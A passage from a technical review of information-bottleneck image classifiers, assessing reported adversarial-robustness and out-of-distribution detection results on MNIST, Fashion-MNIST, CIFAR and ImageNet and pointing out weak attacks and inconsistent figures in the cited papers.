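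Qian and colleagues proposed a VIB classifier that learns from a second network, trained beforehand on clean images. The VIB classifier learns to reproduce the second network's output for the clean image, even when given an attacked version, rather than to predict labels directly. The method also uses a neural network to estimate mutual information, so it need not assume that each image's codes follow a bell curve.

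After training on PGD images, this classifier had 93.6% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 88.3% for ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, slightly below 8/255, it had 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.1%. The bottleneck alone did not produce this gain, since a version trained on PGD images without the second network scored only 56.3% on CIFAR-10. That version also had lower clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, at 74.6% compared with 90.2%.

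The CIFAR-10 figures are probably too high. The undefended network in the same test kept 46.4% accuracy, while Korshunova and colleagues' undefended network fell to 0% under stronger attacks. The proposed classifier is a fairly small network from 2021, and its 75.8% would put it level with the best network on Bunzel's list, which has 75.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### Later variants with limited tests

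Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, also estimate mutual information with a second network. "Adversarial" in the title refers to the competition between the two networks during training, not to training on attacked images. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, their method kept 72.1% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 36.1% for dropout, 16.4% for VIB and 7.9% for an ordinary network. In most of their FGSM tests, VIB did no better than dropout, a much simpler technique.

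Dropout beat their method on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at ε = 0.05, by 46.5% to 41.8%, although they describe their method as the best across all datasets and attacks. DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 1.40 to fool their CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 1.11 for VIB, 1.02 for dropout and 0.50 for the ordinary network. These tests did not include PGD, the attack that exposed VIB's weakness on MNIST.

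*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists four checks for gradient masking. Two are the same comparison of FGSM with PGD. Another is passed if accuracy under an attack with no budget limit is either 0% or at chance level, although chance-level accuracy could mean that the attack had stalled.

*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) presents a bottleneck method for training on data with wrong labels. It argues on theoretical grounds that the method inherits VIB's robustness to attack, and tests the method on perturbed images. The 2021 results make similarity to VIB a weak reason to expect robustness.

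### VUB on ImageNet

Weingarten and colleagues tested VUB, the version of VIB that also rewards uncertain predictions, on features from Inception-v3. They ran FGSM on the full ImageNet validation set and a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on 1% of it. In the table, a lower FGSM success rate and a larger Carlini-Wagner distance indicate greater robustness.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | FGSM success, ε = 0.1 | FGSM success, ε = 0.5 | Carlini-Wagner distance |
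|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 77.2% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 788 |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 73.7% | 59.5% | 63.9% | 3,917 |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 72.8% | 53.5% | 62.0% | 3,318 |
| VIB, β = 0.1 | 72.1% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 3,318 |
| VUB, β = 0.001 | 75.5% | 62.8% | 66.4% | 2,666 |
| VUB, β = 0.01 | 75.0% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 1,564 |
| VUB, β = 0.1 | 74.8% | 57.9% | 64.8% | 3,575 |

VIB and VUB both reduced the success rate of FGSM and increased the Carlini-Wagner distance, but lost some clean accuracy. VUB lost less accuracy than VIB but was usually less robust. At ε = 0.5, FGSM succeeded more often against VUB than against VIB at every β.

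FGSM's success rate against the original network fell from 68.9% to 67.7% when ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The best possible attack's success rate can't fall as ε rises, because every change within 0.1 is also within 0.5. The original network had no defence, so FGSM's single large step is a more likely cause of the drop than masking. The step moves nearly every pixel value by the full 0.5 and can overshoot images that would have fooled the network.

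If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack with ε = 0.5 can turn every photograph into the same grey square. A classifier would then be right only 0.1% of the time, because ImageNet has 1,000 equally common classes. The worst-case attack success rate is therefore at least 99.9% for every classifier in the table, and the differences within the 62.0% to 67.7% range show only how well each one resists FGSM.

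The Carlini-Wagner distances are also hard to interpret. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no L2 change to a 299-by-299 colour image, the usual input for Inception-v3, can exceed 518. The reported distances must therefore use a larger scale, such as 0–255, or be squared. The increase from 788 to 3,917 is fivefold if they are ordinary distances, but only 2.2-fold if they are squared. The table also gives the same distance, 3,318, and the same standard deviation for two VIB settings, which may be a copying mistake.

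### Bottlenecks combined with adversarial training

Some recent bottleneck methods have AutoAttack results, but they start from adversarial training. The dual-teacher method in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* trains an 18-layer network to imitate two larger ones, one trained on clean images and one on attacked images. The table compares its "joint distillation" version with earlier methods at a perturbation size of 8/255, with results in per cent. TRADES is a standard form of adversarial training, and RSLAD is robust distillation without a bottleneck. InfoAT, HBaR and IBD use bottleneck ideas.

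| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 47.8 | 25.5 |
| TRADES | 83.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 |
| InfoAT | 84.0 | 49.8 | 25.5 |
| HBaR | 85.1 | 49.8 | 25.3 |
| RSLAD | 83.4 | 51.5 | 28.4 |
| IBD, one teacher | 83.6 | 51.8 | 29.0 |
| Joint distillation, two teachers | 84.0 | 51.9 | 28.8 |

These results are more believable than the earlier ones because AutoAttack is a stronger test and the scores are close to those of other adversarially trained networks. The bottleneck adds little. InfoAT and HBaR are level with TRADES on CIFAR-10. IBD beats RSLAD by 0.3 points, or about 29 of the 10,000 test images, which is small enough to be chance.

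Unlike VIB and CEB, IBD and joint distillation have no noisy code and do not calculate mutual information. They make the smaller network's features resemble those of the larger one, and treat this as an approximation to the bottleneck objective. Their results show that classifiers trained using the bottleneck idea can have real robustness, but are not evidence that compressing a noisy code makes a classifier robust.

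Researchers also study noisy and compressed codes outside image classification. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) tests whether limiting the code to a fixed set of values helps protect radio-signal classifiers.

### Claims and tests

| Source | Claim | Attack used | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alemi and colleagues | VIB is more robust than ordinary networks on MNIST | FGSM; Carlini-Wagner | Yes: PGD with restarts reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.2 |
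| Alemi and colleagues | VIB resists targeted attacks on ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, 30 images | None on these classifiers, but the original attack changed every label |
| Fischer; Fischer and Alemi | CEB matches or beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 or 20 steps; transfer attacks | Yes, on a smaller network: at most 15.8% at 8/255 |
| Fischer and Alemi | CEB helps large networks on ImageNet | Targeted PGD, 20 steps | No AutoAttack result |
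| Qian and colleagues | VIB with a reference network improves adversarial training | FGSM; PGD, 40 steps | No AutoAttack result |
| Zhai and Zhang | Their bottleneck is more robust than VIB | FGSM; DeepFool | No PGD or AutoAttack result |
| Weingarten and colleagues | VIB and VUB are more robust than the original network on ImageNet | FGSM; Carlini-Wagner | No AutoAttack result; at ε = 0.5, a grey square would defeat every classifier |
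| *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* | Two teachers improve the balance of clean and robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Already uses the standard strong test |

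## Information-bottleneck classifiers as detectors

A VIB or CEB classifier offers two detection scores. The classifier entropy, H, measures how evenly the predicted probability is spread over the classes:

H(x) = −Σ_c p_c(x) log p_c(x).

The rate, R, measures how far an image's code distribution is from the average one. An ordinary network gives H but not R, because it has no code distribution. A high value of either score indicates an abnormal image.

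### When the two scores disagree

H depends on how well the decoder separates the classes, while R depends on how common the image's code is. An image of a garment halfway between a shirt and a coat may get a probability of 50% for each class, which gives H = 0.69 nats, but R can still be low if the training set has many such garments.

In 2018, Alemi and colleagues applied VIB to Fashion-MNIST and found that rate and entropy could disagree in both directions. Some test images had low rates but high entropy, often because the network split its prediction equally between two classes. One handbag had a high rate, probably because of its unusually long handle, but the network classified it as a handbag with certainty. In another test, the ten images with the highest rates included two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers, and the network labelled both correctly.

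A high rate does not prove that an image is an outlier. In a test that mixed 10,000 normal images with 10,000 upside-down ones, only five of the ten images with the highest rates were upside down. The ten images had codes near the boundaries between classes or far from the common codes.

### Outliers and errors on Fashion-MNIST

In their main experiment, Alemi and colleagues used a code of three numbers and modelled the average code distribution as a mixture of 200 normal distributions. The VIB classifier was 92.8% accurate, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for detecting four kinds of outlier and the classifier's errors on normal test images. T is the softmax temperature, as in ODIN.

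| Images to detect | Ordinary, H | Ordinary, H at T = 100 | VIB, H | VIB, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.6 |
| MNIST digits | 73.2 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| Garments flipped left to right | 66.0 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Garments upside down | 85.6 | 92.1 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| The classifier's own errors | 91.3 | 74.7 | 91.2 | 84.7 |

Within the VIB classifier, R was better than H at detecting every kind of outlier, but H was better at detecting errors. This makes sense if most errors are on ordinary-looking garments that could belong to either of two classes.

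The low scores for left-right flips are partly due to the dataset, because some flipped items, such as T-shirts, still look normal. The shoes in Fashion-MNIST nearly all point left, however, and flipping markedly raised the rates of sandals, trainers and ankle boots, which make up three of the ten classes. A detector that caught every flipped shoe and guessed on everything else would have an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%.

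Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, made the ordinary network competitive with R. The scaled network did better than R on noise and upside-down garments, but worse on digits and slightly worse on left-right flips. Alemi and colleagues report that temperature scaling also improved their VIB networks, but they give no figures.

The same change made the ordinary network much worse at detecting its own errors. At a high temperature, the entropy is approximately

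H ≈ log K − Var(z) / (2T²),

where K is the number of classes and Var(z) is the variance of the logits. Suppose a pair of trousers has a logit of 10 for one class and 0 for the other nine, and an ambiguous garment has 10 for both shirt and coat and 0 for the other eight. At T = 1, the entropies are almost zero and about 0.7, so the ambiguous garment looks riskier. The variances are 9 and 16, so at T = 100 the ambiguous garment has the lower entropy and looks more normal than the trousers. An outlier with weak logits for every class has a small variance and therefore a high entropy, which is why the same scaling can help with outliers.

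### Fischer's detection table

Fischer repeated the experiment in 2020 with a code of four numbers and added images altered by the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The paper lists these adversarial images as an OOD set, alongside noise, digits and upside-down garments. It reports only R for the bottleneck classifiers, because H was always worse, and does not include temperature scaling for the ordinary network.

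Each cell below gives the FPR95 followed by the AUROC, in per cent. Fischer does not state which images count as positive, but they are presumably the in-distribution ones, as in the earlier work from which the paper takes its metrics. Compression is much stronger at ρ = 0 (β = 0.5) than at ρ = 4 (β = 0.018).

| Images to detect | Ordinary, H | VIB, ρ = 4, R | VIB, ρ = 0, R | CEB, ρ = 0, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
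| Random noise | 35.8 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 80.6 / 57.1 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| MNIST digits | 59.0 / 88.4 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 12.3 / 66.7 | 0.1 / 94.4 |
| Garments upside down | 66.8 / 88.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 17.3 / 52.7 | 0.0 / 90.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner images | 15.4 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 98.7 | 0.0 / 99.7 |
| *Success rate of the attack* | *100.0* | *55.2* | *35.8* | *35.8* |

The VIB classifier with the weakest compression detected everything perfectly, while the one with strong compression accepted 80.6% of the noise. Fischer concludes that keeping more information than the label requires may not harm detection, but keeping too little does. This conclusion fits poorly with the paper's main hypothesis, that classifiers are bad at OOD detection because they retain too much information.

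The perfect scores are also much better than those from 2018, when R had an AUROC of 92.7% on digits and 89.7% on upside-down garments. The paper does not explain the improvement, though the later code had one more dimension and the compression strength may have differed.

Four of the AUROCs are impossible given the FPR95 beside them, since an AUROC must be at least 0.95 × (1 − FPR95). For CEB, the minimum is 95.0% on upside-down garments and 94.9% on digits, but the reported values are 90.7% and 94.4%. For the VIB classifier with ρ = 0, the minimum is 78.6% on upside-down garments and 83.3% on digits, but the reported values are 52.7% and 66.7%. The journal version of Fischer's paper contains the same figures. Averaging over several networks cannot explain them, because if the limit holds for every network, it also holds for the averages.

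The mistake is probably in the AUROCs. Fischer also reports an AUPR-In of 100.0% for CEB on upside-down garments, but with equal numbers of normal and flipped images, an AUROC of 90.7% would limit the AUPR-In to about 95%. In all four rows, the FPR95 and the AUPR-In are consistent with each other but not with the AUROC. If the AUROCs are wrong, R worked better in those rows than they suggest.

### The Carlini-Wagner images

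The attack results have a more serious weakness. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no distance limit, so success rates of 55.2% and 35.8% suggest that the attack's search was failing, as may also have happened in the ImageNet test by Alemi and colleagues. A likely cause is gradient masking, which Korshunova and colleagues later found in similar classifiers.

Fischer ran the attack with a software library's default settings. The paper does not mention averaging the gradient over the noise in the code, or any attempt to keep the rate low. It also does not state whether the detection scores cover all the attacked images or only those that fooled the classifier.

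An attack that isn't designed to keep the rate R low may produce images that are unusually easy to detect with R. In the earlier example with a code mean of 3 for cats and −3 for dogs, using a mixture as the average distribution gives every normal image a rate of 0.69 nats. An attack that stops just past the boundary might move a cat's mean to −0.1, where the rate is about 42 nats because almost no training image has a code there. If the attack continued to −3, the rate would fall to 0.69 nats, the same as for a real dog. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary when κ = 0, and the images with the highest rates in the 2018 experiment included some near class boundaries.

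The figures cannot hold against every attack. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, R caught every Carlini-Wagner image. If it did the same for all attacks, and the clean error were 7%, as in the 2018 experiment, Tramèr's formula would give a robust accuracy with detection of at least 100 − 5 − 0 − 7 = 88%, even against an attacker who could change the image by any amount. That is impossible, because such an attacker could replace a picture of a shirt with an ordinary picture of a handbag, which R should accept. Fischer does not claim such a guarantee, and the result holds only for the images this attack produced.

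### What a fair test would require

A fair test would give the attacker access to R as well as the classifier. One way is to add the rate to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ) + d · R(x + δ).

Here g rewards a wrong label, and d sets how strongly the attack penalizes a high rate. Since R is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, its gradient is easy to compute or estimate. If the classifier samples its code at test time, the attacker also needs to use expectation over transformation (EOT).

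Before attacking the detector, testers should check that the attack fools the classifier alone on nearly every image when the size of the change is unlimited. They should then limit that size, try several values of d with many restarts, and choose the threshold for R using clean images. The planted-image tests of Zimmermann and colleagues could show whether the attack is strong enough. Robust accuracy with detection would be a better final measure than AUROC.

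No published test of this kind appears to exist for R itself. Korshunova and colleagues measured only the accuracy of bottleneck classifiers. The closest experiment is in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020), which trained an invertible network on ImageNet with a bottleneck loss. An invertible network turns an image into a code of the same size, from which it can recover the image exactly. This lets it estimate the probability density of the image itself. The detector rejects an image if this density is unusually low or high.

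Mackowiak and colleagues ran targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on the classifier alone and on both the classifier and the detector. To attack the detector, they added a term to the attack's objective with a weight of 66 or 1,000. Attacks on the classifier alone needed changes about twice as large as those for an ordinary ResNet-50. Attacks on both needed still larger changes, and even at the higher weight the detector worked reasonably well in some settings. They describe the detector as partially robust.

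Unlike in the example with cats and dogs, attacks that required a more confident wrong label were easier to detect. A full-size code can be unusual in many more ways than a code with three or four numbers, so this detector's behaviour is only a rough guide to R's.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* tested another density-based detector, PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of an image from its pixels. Images from an ordinary PGD attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, had much lower probabilities than clean ones. When the attack could also use PixelCNN, it found misclassified images with higher probabilities than the originals, and the detector caught none of them at a false alarm rate of 1%.

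A term very similar to R also appears in an earlier defence. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) proposes classifiers that model how images of each class arise, and detectors that reject improbable images. It reports that these detectors work against many attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the classifier draws ten codes for each possible class and adds up several scores. Part of the sum is the log probability of the code under a standard normal distribution minus its log probability under the encoder's distribution. On average, this difference equals minus the rate. The sum also includes scores for how well the code reproduces the image and predicts the class, so results for this defence can't show how well R would work alone.

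### Outlier detection by later bottleneck models

Neither Alemi and colleagues nor Fischer tested R as a detector on colour photographs. In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) tested the density from an invertible network on CIFAR-10. Their bottleneck adds a tiny amount of noise to the image, so the code keeps far more information than a VIB code. A weight in the loss sets the balance between classifying images and modelling their density.

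The table gives AUROCs in per cent. The balanced network mislabelled 10.3% of clean images, compared with 6.5% for an ordinary ResNet.

| Images to detect | Density only | Balanced | Classification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with rotated colours | 70.7 | 78.8 | 57.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with slight noise | 91.1 | 77.2 | 50.2 |
| Coloured drawings of CIFAR-10 classes | 85.7 | 67.3 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet photographs, shrunk | 55.8 | 54.6 | 54.4 |

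Three of these sets show the same classes as CIFAR-10, so they test covariate shift. Every version performed close to chance on the ImageNet photographs, the only set with different content.

Ardizzone and colleagues also measured how much H rose, on average, when classifiers received images from these sets. It rose by 0.17 for a VIB classifier and 0.18 for the ResNet, so VIB gave no advantage on this measure. They did not report R for VIB.

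Mackowiak and colleagues' ImageNet network had similarly uneven results on corrupted photographs. The version they considered most robust had an AUROC of 96.5% for fog and 94.8% for Gaussian noise, but only 30.9% for snow, so it usually ranked snowy images as more normal than clean ones.

Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, keep the information that VIB discards. Their classifier, AENIB, has a VIB code for predicting the label and a second code, z_n, for the rest of the image. Training pushes z_n to contain nothing about the label and requires the two codes together to reproduce the image. The detector's score is the sum of −½‖z_n‖², which is low when z_n is unusual, and the Dirichlet score, which is high when nearly all the probability goes to one class.

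The table gives AUROCs in per cent with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Classifier and score | SVHN | LSUN | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, largest probability | 94 | 94 | 92 | 86 | 64 |
| VIB, largest probability | 95 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 76 |
| VIB, Dirichlet | 97 | 96 | 94 | 88 | 78 |
| AENIB, Dirichlet | 90 | 95 | 92 | 86 | 80 |
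| AENIB, Dirichlet and second code | 98 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 79 |

Using the same detection score, VIB was much better than the ordinary network on faces and only slightly better, or no better, on the other sets. AENIB's second code raised the AUROC by 4 to 8 points on house numbers, scenes and ImageNet photographs, but did not help on CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble those in CIFAR-10. The gains came from information unrelated to the label, which is further evidence against the idea that retaining such information makes a classifier worse at detecting outliers.

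Jeong and colleagues also used a harder benchmark, in which corrupted CIFAR-10 images and some ImageNet photographs count as normal. AENIB averaged 87.2% AUROC over four OOD sets. With the Dirichlet score alone, VIB averaged 79.9% and an ordinary network 77.3%. The comparison again leaves out R for VIB.

The AENIB paper measured robustness to attacks but did not test whether AENIB could detect them. It used randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of an image and guarantees that the resulting label won't change if the image is altered by less than a certain L2 distance. At a distance of 0.1, the guarantee covered 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images for AENIB and 39.6% for VIB. A low attack success rate may only mean that the attack missed adversarial images that exist, whereas this guarantee rules them out within the stated distance. However, it applies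 to the smoothed classifier's labels and not to a detector.
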